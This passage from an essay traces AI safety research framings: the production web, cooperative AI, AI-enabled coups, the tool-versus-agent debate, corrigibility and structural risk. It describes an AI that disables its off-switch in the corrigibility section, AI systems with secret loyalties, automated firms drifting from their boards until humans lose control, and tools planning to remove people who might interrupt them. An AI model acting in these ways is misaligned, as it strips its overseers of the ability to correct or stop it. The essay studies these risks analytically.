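- Adrian Weller planned to study AI agents that police other agents, and also to analyse simple models of evolving agents.

None of the summaries is about democracy.

A wider count, which includes any grant on many interacting AI systems or on automation across the economy, comes to seven. David Parkes proposed to apply the economics of incentives to large populations of AIs with different owners. Michael Wellman studied how trading algorithms might destabilize financial markets, and Moshe Vardi got $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work. Two more grants partly fit. Francesca Rossi worked on joint decisions by people and machines, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI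 had cooperation among several agents as one aim. Of the remaining 30 grants, 19 were about how a single system learns, reasons or stays safe.

Grace also won a grant. In her summary, she warned that humans might lose control of what happens, but the work she described was comparing brains with supercomputers and searching for sudden jumps in past technologies. Both bear on when AI arrives and how abruptly.

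Without the rejected applications, nobody can tell from the count whether reviewers turned such projects down or researchers never proposed them. The workshop list suggests one reason for the result. AI Impacts marked some projects "concrete", meaning they were more likely to have specific questions and feasible methods. It did not mark the questions about democracy and evolutionary dynamics, and it marked only two sub-questions of the one about capital-holders. A computer scientist who read the list in February 2015 would have found it much easier to propose a system that learns human preferences than a study of these questions.

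### How many people, how many machines

Five years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed a way of sorting technical research that made the imbalance easier to see. They described people's use of AI as delegation and counted both sides, humans first:

- **Single/single:** one person delegates to one AI system.
- **Single/multi:** one person delegates to several systems.
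- **Multi/single:** several people share one system.
- **Multi/multi:** several people delegate to several systems.

An institution counts as one person if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it that way.

Most technical work that people cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk was single/single, meaning that it dealt with one human stakeholder and one AI system. Critch and Krueger understood this focus, because getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard, and if AI wiped out humanity, people could always describe that as a failure to do what they wanted. But they doubted that the world would stay single/single for long, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. Once one developer can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of the control, the creators may disagree over how to use it, and other groups will copy it.

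It is less clear whether researchers need to prepare for it in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which example is the better guide and argued for technical preparation in either case. Even so, 12 of their 29 research directions are single/single and only 4 are multi/multi.

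They also outlined a danger that no single developer would cause. Autonomous corporations might replace human-run ones in finance, manufacturing, mining and forestry until they could sustain an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and no influence over what these firms consume or pollute.

### The production web

Critch turned that sketch into a story on 31 March 2021. In Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the story goes roughly like this:

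1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business. Managers soon find that it can do nearly their whole job.
2. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind, so the rest follow.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster that way. Together with highly automated factories they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
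4. Within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the web's human workers, who leave with generous payments.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Antitrust law is no help, since it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
6. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it.
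7. People eventually agree that something has gone wrong, but by then they depend on the web and cannot shut it down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

Critch then changed details of the story to show that the ending would stay the same. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In others, banks keep up by automating themselves, or countries with strict rules loosen them when companies move to countries with lax ones. He called such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off comes back. Aligning or shutting down one company would do little against such a process, because another would take over its role.

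He described slow and fast versions, including one in which automated trading organizations go from launch to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. The number of powers and the speed of takeoff can therefore vary independently.

Critch complained that hardly anyone connected the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk from AI with those who thought in technical terms about processes like these. Researchers in the second group, for instance, trained several AI agents together and watched alliances or overuse of shared resources emerge. He wrote that the people in the field who had noticed such risks came mostly from the humanities and social sciences.

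Readers disagreed about the post's value. One alignment researcher made everyone he mentored study it, but he objected to its assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient practice. He argued that large firms can stay inefficient for years and that customers may rebel. Another reader found the post well written but called it a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems do come from agents.

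### Would aligned firms serve their shareholders?

Christiano objected in the comments under the post that firms with aligned AI would automate, trade with one another and produce as much as they could, as in the story, but would do it for their shareholders. He asked at what point such a firm would start spending its resources against its owners' interests, and why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. He thought that an AI that kept directors content with each decision while leading them towards their deaths would plainly be misaligned, and that the purpose of alignment research is to prevent this.

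He also doubted that competition would squeeze out spending on human needs. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saves 99 per cent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, keeping people alive and well would cost very little relative to an economy of that size.

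Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells it to skip them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the directors accept this because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages deals between competitors.

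These figures are invented for illustration. Two firms each earn their shareholders 3 if both boards keep their checks. If only one board drops its checks, its firm gains 2 from speed, at its rival's expense, but loses 1 because its AI drifts from what the shareholders want. If both boards drop them, neither firm is faster and each loses 1. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
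|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by dropping its checks, and the same goes for B. Both boards end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on how much the drift lowers a board's payoff. If alignment is so good that the drift doesn't lower it at all, both boards drop their checks and still get 3, as Christiano would expect. If alignment is so poor that the drift lowers it by 3, both boards keep their checks, because dropping them gives a board 2 instead of 3 if its rival keeps them, and 0 instead of 1 if its rival drops them. The trap exists only when the drift lowers the payoff by more than 0 but less than the 2 gained from speed.

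Critch's story needs AI that seems good enough to leave unsupervised but does serious harm over time. As the harm grows, restoring the checks should become worthwhile, and Christiano's doubts are strongest at that point. In Critch's story, though, by the time people are sure of the harm, they can no longer act on it. How long boards would have to act depends on how visible the drift is, and neither man had data on that.

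The game also leaves out everyone who owns no shares. If outsiders lose 10 from the drift, neither board changes its choice, because other people bear the loss. In Christiano's version, shareholders might be safe while people without shares depend on taxes, which he mentioned, and on governments that still answer to them.

Carl Shulman, who had built the race model with two others, thought governments would act because a handful of major powers could coerce any company and, if their AI advisers were honest, would learn that extinction was coming. He expected these powers to cooperate as they have in avoiding nuclear war, rather than as they have on climate change. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humanity would die out this century because two or more cultures raced to the bottom on control of their technology. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 per cent chance.

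Christiano considered work on single/single alignment the easiest way to reduce the danger. Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, added that aligned AI could later do much of the research on cooperation. Critch instead wanted newcomers to work on bargaining, since companies already had a strong motive to make their systems obey them.

### Cooperative AI

In the game above, an enforceable fine of 2 for dropping checks would solve the problem. If the other firm kept its checks, a firm would then get 2 for dropping its own and 3 for keeping them. If the other firm dropped its checks, it would get 0 for dropping its own and 1 for keeping them. But each firm has to be able to verify what the other does and trust the enforcer. Research on cooperative AI deals with problems of this kind. The 2015 workshop list had included the question of whether artificial agents could make and monitor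 commitments better than people can. In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, set out a programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for developing AI systems that understand other agents, communicate with them, make credible commitments and work within institutions.

The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, more than twice the total of the Future of Life Institute's first 37 grants. In 2025 it published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and dozens of co-authors, which sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal may still miscoordinate, like two cars that swerve the same way. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. The paper lists seven risk factors, including selection pressures,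 which resemble the evolutionary dynamics of the 2015 list. Late in 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considered the possibility that general intelligence would first emerge from many weaker agents that trade skills, and proposed markets with rules and oversight to contain them.

Funding helped this field grow, and so did better AI systems to experiment on. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues ran an experiment that would have been impossible in 2015. They had groups of language-model agents share simulated resources such as a fishery, and most models used them up. The experiment tests how AI agents treat one another, not whether human owners keep their property or voters keep their influence. Researchers took up the workshop's questions about capital and democracy only in the later literature on gradual disempowerment.

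### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. They started by observing that anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed many people to cooperate, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their consent.

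They described three ways this could happen. Leaders may replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone inside a company or government may give AI systems a secret loyalty, which spreads as others, including the armed forces, adopt the systems. Or a few people may have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. They proposed rules that stop AI from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the strongest systems.

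The idea was old by then. Besides Bostrom's 2005 note, the economist Bryan Caplan had written about lasting totalitarian rule for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited. Emails from a later lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders argued privately in 2017 about whether their company's structure might let one of them become a dictator. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Influential people took the danger seriously, yet it received no detailed treatment of this kind for years.

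The opposition between one power and many may have been partly to blame. When people discussed a unipolar outcome, they usually asked whether the dominant AI would be aligned. By that standard, a small group with an obedient AI counted as a success, and some researchers saw such a group as the solution. In 2021, Kosoy suspected that the only option was to give aligned AIs a large head start over unaligned ones. People who hope a responsible project will gain an overwhelming lead have little reason to study what its leaders might do with that lead. The race model also gives little reason to study this, because it treats mergers as a gain for safety.

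Other explanations are also plausible. Before about 2023, AI could not do the job of a soldier or an official, so there was little to analyse in detail. Many people considered a dictatorship less serious than extinction. Critch and Krueger, for instance, deliberately left out futures in which humans survive but do not flourish, to avoid arguments over what counts as such a future. Few people in the field knew the political science of coups. Researchers who work for an AI company, or hope to, may also hesitate to name its leaders as a threat, although it is hard to find anyone who has said so.

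### How far the axis steered the work

Bostrom's vocabulary came years before the race model, the workshop and the grants, which is consistent with it having influenced them. Some researchers also gave the distinction between one dominant power and many as their reason for a project. Grace's workshop and Critch's post used the word "multipolar" to draw attention to neglected risks, so the distinction helped people name what the field was missing rather than hiding it.

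Most work was about a single system and its user, which is equally relevant whether one power wins or many remain, so it did not cluster neatly around either outcome. The 2015 grants went largely to computer scientists who already studied such systems, and some of them would probably have done similar work if nobody had written about singletons. On the multipolar side, researchers built formal models of races early, but work on the world after the race consisted of Bostrom's paper on evolution, Hanson's book and a list of questions.

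The production web is the clearest case of a known risk that got little technical work. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said he was sceptical of most of the research Critch recommended. Critch replied that this scepticism was a major reason he expected the subject to stay neglected for at least three to five more years. The sceptics he had in mind understood the risk and had argued about it at length, but they thought work on alignment would do more to reduce it.

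## Tool or agent

Most people in these debates, whether they expected one dominant AI or many, pictured systems that pursue goals of their own. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that picture in May 2012. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it, partly because its arguments assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

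Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. By his definition, agents and tools both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, the action's likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the step that follows, so they can choose to build either an agent or a tool. An early response, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the difference with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out the first plan if it scored that plan higher, whereas a tool would print both for a person to read.

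Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from a supposedly "Friendly" superintelligent agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a plan to launch such an agent would get none. In his view, a tool would let people test a goal by reading how the machine would pursue it, and might be so useful that it made all earlier theory of Friendliness irrelevant.

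Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to outrun rivals. He answered that a programmer that reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. The reply that followed was mostly about design, though his point was about people and their incentives.

### Advice as an engineering problem

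Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool sounds simple only when described in English. Karnofsky had sketched one as a short program in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (GiveWell, 2011). The program would work out what the user wants, predict the outcome of every possible action and report the best action.

Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can check every action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its suggestions depend on those shortcuts as well as the user's wishes.

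Reporting the answer is also hard. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might instead reward the machine for predictions that its user understands and that come true. A commenter imagined a patient asking such a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfills the prediction and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

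Karnofsky responded by proposing a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. People would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, ask about its effects, and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for. He said the programs predict the next signal without describing what happens to people.

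He also denied that most software gives advice. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Above all, he thought that building a safe tool would take almost the same skills as building a safe agent. If so, the institute had little reason to change its work, whichever side won the argument.

### Bostrom's four kinds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range aims, and a tool is software not designed to pursue goals. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, sorts these kinds by how far the system pursues goals and how much say people keep in what it does.

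| | People keep directing it | It runs by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursues goals** | Genie, or an oracle built as a tightly constrained agent | Sovereign |
| **Has no goals** | Tool, including some oracles | "Autonomous tool", such as a program that keeps turning scientific papers into readable books |

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents covers only the bottom-left and top-right cells of this table. It treats the two properties as one, so the other two cells are easy to overlook.

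Grace also doubted that having a say in a genie's plan is always worth much. A genie could describe its plan before acting, but the future is too large to describe in full, so it would have to pick out what might bother the listener. That helps if the genie knows about a troubling feature and is unsure how people would feel about it. If it is wrong about their values, it has no reason to mention the detail they would object to.

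Bostrom thought tools might only seem safe. Software that searches for solutions may also plan its own search, and a powerful search could find a plan that begins with getting more computers and removing people who might interrupt. He concluded that in that case programmers would do better to build an agent openly, because they could then see which criteria determine its output. He also noted that a perfectly working oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.

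### Pressure towards agents

A short post from 2014, *Tools want to become agents*, observed that a tool AI asked for the best plan will consider all its owner's resources. One of these is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

In 2016 the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two broader reasons why tool AIs would not last. One is economic. As an AI gets faster, a human check takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check makes the process about 11 per cent faster. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it needs only 5.4 minutes, and dropping the check makes the process about 12 times as fast.

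A similar shift happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A program that can act can choose which data to collect, while a pure tool learns only from the data people give it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool.

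Gwern considered Google Maps a doubtful example of a tool. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google presumably tests variations to see which ones increase use. Gwern called it a "secret agent" with a goal that its users cannot see.

By then Karnofsky had largely given up his argument. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls once guessing that the tool-agent distinction explained why so few AI experts supported the institute. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more of these experts, he found that most were just not interested and had no considered objection. When *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher respond with a distinction like his. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, also seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to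 read a system's reasoning.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on AI risk. Funders rarely say this so directly. His account links the distinction between tools and agents to a large amount of funding, but only loosely, because he gave more weight to the experts' lack of counterarguments than to reinforcement learning. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

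### Services instead of minds

K. Eric Drexler at FHI made the fullest case for the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that people who studied superintelligence had borrowed an idealized model of a human decision-maker and applied it to machines. He started instead from how developers produce AI and the services they sell, such as translation. In his model, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, developers can create new services faster as AI automates more of AI research, until the services together cover almost everything a superintelligent agent could do. Agents are one product among many in this model, and progress does not depend on them.

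Bostrom argued in 2014 that nobody could write special software for every task in an economy, because the tasks would change before the programmers finished. Drexler's model addresses this problem by including the development of new software among the services.

Gwern's learning argument is harder to answer. A single system that learns from many tasks and chooses its own data may outperform a collection of specialized ones. Someone also has to decide which services to use, and in what order, throughout a project that lasts months. If people automate that job, they have built an agent out of services. Drexler held that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That is plausible for a board that meets quarterly, but less so for a trading firm.

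Developers have since built general models that translate, write code and answer questions, which counts against Drexler's expectation of specialized systems. His prediction about AI research has held up better, as automation there has advanced without relying on one program that rewrites itself. He also devoted a chapter to risks that AI services would bring even without dangerous agents, including more powerful bad actors and seductive, addictive products.

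### Research on agents

If advanced AI will be an agent, people need to know whether it will let them correct it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong named this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). An agent can have a reason to resist correction. Suppose it scores 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. It can expect 8 points if it leaves the switch alone, but it gets 9 if it disables the switch and loses 1 point for doing so.

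Programmers could compensate the system by giving it 10 whenever the operators press the switch. The system then expects 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch. But it also gets 10 if the switch is broken, so it won't use any resources to repair it. Soares and his co-authors examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

They relied on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with almost any goal have an incentive to avoid shutdown. Karnofsky had complained that Omohundro's paper defined AI as having goals. The assumption was older than the dispute over tools, and some of this research would probably have gone ahead without that dispute.

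Work on power-seeking also started from agents. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments most goals favour keeping options open. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy turned the old question of whether people would build tools or agents into an explicit premise. He put an 80 per cent probability on there being strong incentives to build planning agents if they become feasible. Forum discussions that link to Yudkowsky's reply include one on safety without goal-directed behaviour, a defence of research on oracles and, in 2024, a proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. These links show that the writers had the exchange in mind, but not that it prompted their work.

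### Language models and the return of the tool

Language models first looked like tools. Developers trained them to predict text, and they responded only when prompted. They had general abilities but took little initiative, which was closer to what Karnofsky had expected than to what MIRI had expected.

Language models did not remain mere tools for long. According to a comment in the thread *AGI isn't just a technology*, in June 2020 someone needed only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Web access, plugins and start-ups devoted to agents followed, and companies now sell agents based on language models as ordinary products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues much as Gwern did that customers want agents and that systems trained to be more effective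 tend to become more driven.

Some researchers have responded by proposing that people build tools on purpose. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world. Bengio and his colleagues proposed it because of the danger of superintelligent agents. They suggested using it, for example, as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's next action does harm and block the action if the estimate were too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to develop the idea.

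Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called in *Close the Gates* (2024) for hard caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. The chapter "Engineering the future" in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, and it calls the rest "Tool AI". An auction bot that bids by itself counts as a tool because it is narrow and weak, although it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition.

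Aguirre adds the conditions that people must not delegate key decisions and that any autonomous part must have a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He concedes that tools would still displace a great deal of labour and could concentrate power in companies or governments. He is unsure whether people can manage such tools.

### A ministry that only takes advice

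The question of whether to build a tool or an agent is about how one system behaves, so it leaves out how relying on a tool can change an institution, even if the tool behaves perfectly.

A hypothetical ministry decides claims for disability benefits in 40 offices. It buys a system that reads each file, recommends a decision and gives reasons. The system can't pay anyone or send a letter, and an official signs every decision. An official who used to decide 8 claims a day now decides 24, so the ministry clears its backlog even though half its staff retire and aren't replaced.

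At first the officials know the work. Of every 100 recommendations the system makes, 4 are wrong. The officials correct 2 of these but also change 1 good recommendation to a wrong one, so their checks remove one error overall. Ten years later, many officials have never decided a claim without a recommendation. They now correct 1 error and introduce 2, so their checks add one error overall. A manager can then reasonably tell them to sign whatever the system recommends, because this will improve the results, but it also takes away the last practice the officials had.

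Experienced staff also lose bargaining power. A strike used to stop payments, and a minister who wanted to cut off an unpopular group needed hundreds of experienced people to go along. Now temporary workers can sign the recommendations. The ministry has less leverage with its supplier because it can no longer threaten to return to manual work. The 40 offices used to make different mistakes, which a claimant's lawyer could compare. Now they all make the same mistakes, and so does the appeals office if it takes the same advice.

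The figures are invented, but there is some evidence for the loss of skill. Gwern mentions drivers who follow satellite navigation and drone operators whose approval was becoming a formality. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to flag growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. There is less evidence on bargaining power.

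A defender of tools can reply that the ministry can stop using the tool. No machine will resist, hide or copy itself, which is an advantage over a hostile agent. The ministry could also prevent much of the decline if officials decided one claim in ten without seeing the advice. If a claim takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with advice, ten claims would take 240 minutes instead of 200. A public body can accept 20 per cent more time, but a company with fast rivals might not, and might drop the practice as the boards in Critch's story drop their checks.

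If the ministry neglects this and later switches the system off, half the staff can decide only half as many claims as before, even if they have kept all their skills. Claimants would wait longer for their money, and few ministers would accept that unless the system had failed badly. So the people in charge of a system can become less and less able to correct it, even if the system is perfectly corrigible.

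Some of the lost skill may not matter. If the recommendations are better than the officials' decisions were, claimants gain, and few people regret forgetting long division once they have a calculator. But who deserves a benefit is partly a political question, and officials who can't judge a file themselves will find it hard to notice that a minister or supplier has quietly changed the standard.

### Where the attention went

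The timing only weakly supports the idea that the distinction between tools and agents steered research, because Omohundro and Yudkowsky were already treating advanced AI as goal-directed in 2008, three years before Karnofsky named the alternative. Stated reasons are stronger evidence here than in the debate over takeoff speed, because Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio all argued explicitly from the difference between agents and other systems. The resulting work included theorems, experiments and a vocabulary for agents, but only a few proposals for tools, most of them about how to keep a system from becoming an agent.

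The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described human dependence on tools in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that automation leaves operators with the hardest interventions and takes away the practice they need for them. Specialists in aviation and industrial control then studied the problem for decades. Few AI safety researchers came from those fields, so the division of labour between disciplines can explain much of why they wrote little about it.

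Gwern's essay shows some influence of the opposition between tools and agents. It describes human overseers who lose their skills until they introduce more errors than they correct, and adds that being a tool does not guarantee safety. But it uses this mainly as a reason to expect that people will replace tools with agents, and then turns to the agents. It does not examine the case in which people keep the tool and continue to sign off on its output.

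## Accident or misuse, and the structural risks left out

By the time Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their essay in 2019, researchers usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. These categories grew out of two research agendas, one from 2016 and one from 2018, and they leave out some harms. For example, a ministry's officials could slowly forget how to judge a claim even though its software works as intended and nobody misuses it.

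### Two agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the research agenda for accidents. It attributed accidents to poor design and sorted them by where the design went wrong, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the designers give the robot the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that is faster, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. If they know the right objective but checking it often is impractical, the robot has to learn from a few checks, because it can't keep asking people whether they have lost something. If the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, the robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or apply what it learned in offices to a factory floor.

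"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem it described and mostly avoided superintelligence, on the grounds that the topic led to needlessly speculative discussions. Ordinary machine-learning researchers could therefore start work with the systems they already had.

Amodei and colleagues recognised risks beyond accidents and misuse. At the end of their paper, they listed six related topics: privacy, fairness, security, transparency, "abuse" (people using machine learning to attack others) and "policy" (economic and social consequences).

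Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set the agenda for research on misuse. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, and the work began with a two-day workshop in Oxford, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). The report covered roughly the next five years and grouped attacks by what they threaten: digital security, through attacks such as automated phishing; physical security, through attacks such as swarms of small drones; and political security, through means such as surveillance and targeted propaganda. It recommended that researchers borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and work out when to hold back a dangerous result.

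Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which someone deliberately uses AI to undermine another's security. This excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and "system-level threats" that arise when actors who mean no harm interact. Their examples were a race to the bottom on safety and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" and said they needed further study. Dafoe and Dario Amodei, the lead author of the 2016 paper, were both co-authors, so some of the people who organized research on accidents and misuse knew in early 2018 that these threats were being left out.

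### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm. Analysts of misuse look at the person who used the technology, and analysts of accidents look at the system that failed and the engineers who built it. In either case, a single agent could have prevented the harm with better motives, more caution or more skill. The remedies are therefore ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology, punishment and better engineering.

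"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" suggests asking how much a risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Often it would hardly change, because someone else in the same position would do the same. The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

A harm is a structural risk if it arises from how AI changes incentives and environments, or from how these shape AI, and if changing one actor's behaviour would not prevent it.

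In one direction, a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. European armies planned to move by rail, on interlocking timetables that made mobilization fast and nearly all-or-nothing. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilized could lose the first battles, so even a defensive government had reason to mobilize early, and its neighbours could not tell this from preparation for an attack. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted to send the whole German army east, away from France, and his chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise such a change. The general in charge of the railways later insisted that it had been possible. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, but any danger they added came from neither accident nor misuse, because the trains ran as designed and were used as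 intended.

AI that makes missile submarines easier to find would put similar pressure on governments, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI would have made a war that started this way more likely, even if no AI system took part in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw the same pressure in cyber operations, where states break into each other's networks in advance to prepare for a crisis. Outside security, AI might favour large firms over small ones, make it more attractive to replace workers, or make personal data more profitable to collect.

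Existing incentives also shape how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Officials on every side can understand the danger of malfunctions and still deploy such weapons to avoid falling behind, much as teams in models of AI races cut precautions.

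Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, because many of them study how bad outcomes happen that nobody intended. They also called for work on shared norms and institutions. A national legislature can change every company's incentives at once, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No such authority exists between countries, but rivals have sometimes agreed to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

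### One crash, three readings

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

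| Reading | What went wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | The software kept reclassifying the woman, for example as a vehicle and as a bicycle, and the brake gave too many false alarms | Better perception, a more precise brake, more testing off public roads |
| **Misuse** | People sent a car onto a public road without its emergency brake to protect its image, and the safety driver was looking at a phone | Punishment, ethical rules for engineers, withdrawal of the company's permission to test |
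| **Structure** | The engineers' careers and the unit's future depended on a smooth ride, and Arizona set few rules for test cars | A braking standard for every company, clear liability, regulators with enough staff to check |

The Uber crash counts as misuse only if the term covers any unethical use of AI. It would not meet Brundage and colleagues' definition, because nobody at Uber wanted to hurt anyone.

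Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome may have been just, but it does little to change what engineers at another company do before an important demonstration.

The structural reading also has a difficulty, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on could probably have prevented this crash and saved the woman's life. That would have done much less to reduce the number of such crashes across the industry, since the engineer's car would still have had to compete with smoother ones. Whether the Uber case counts as structural therefore depends on whether one wants to explain this death or the rate of such deaths. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to show that what looks like a simple accident can also have structural causes in the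 incentives behind it.

### Where each picture of AI sends the effort

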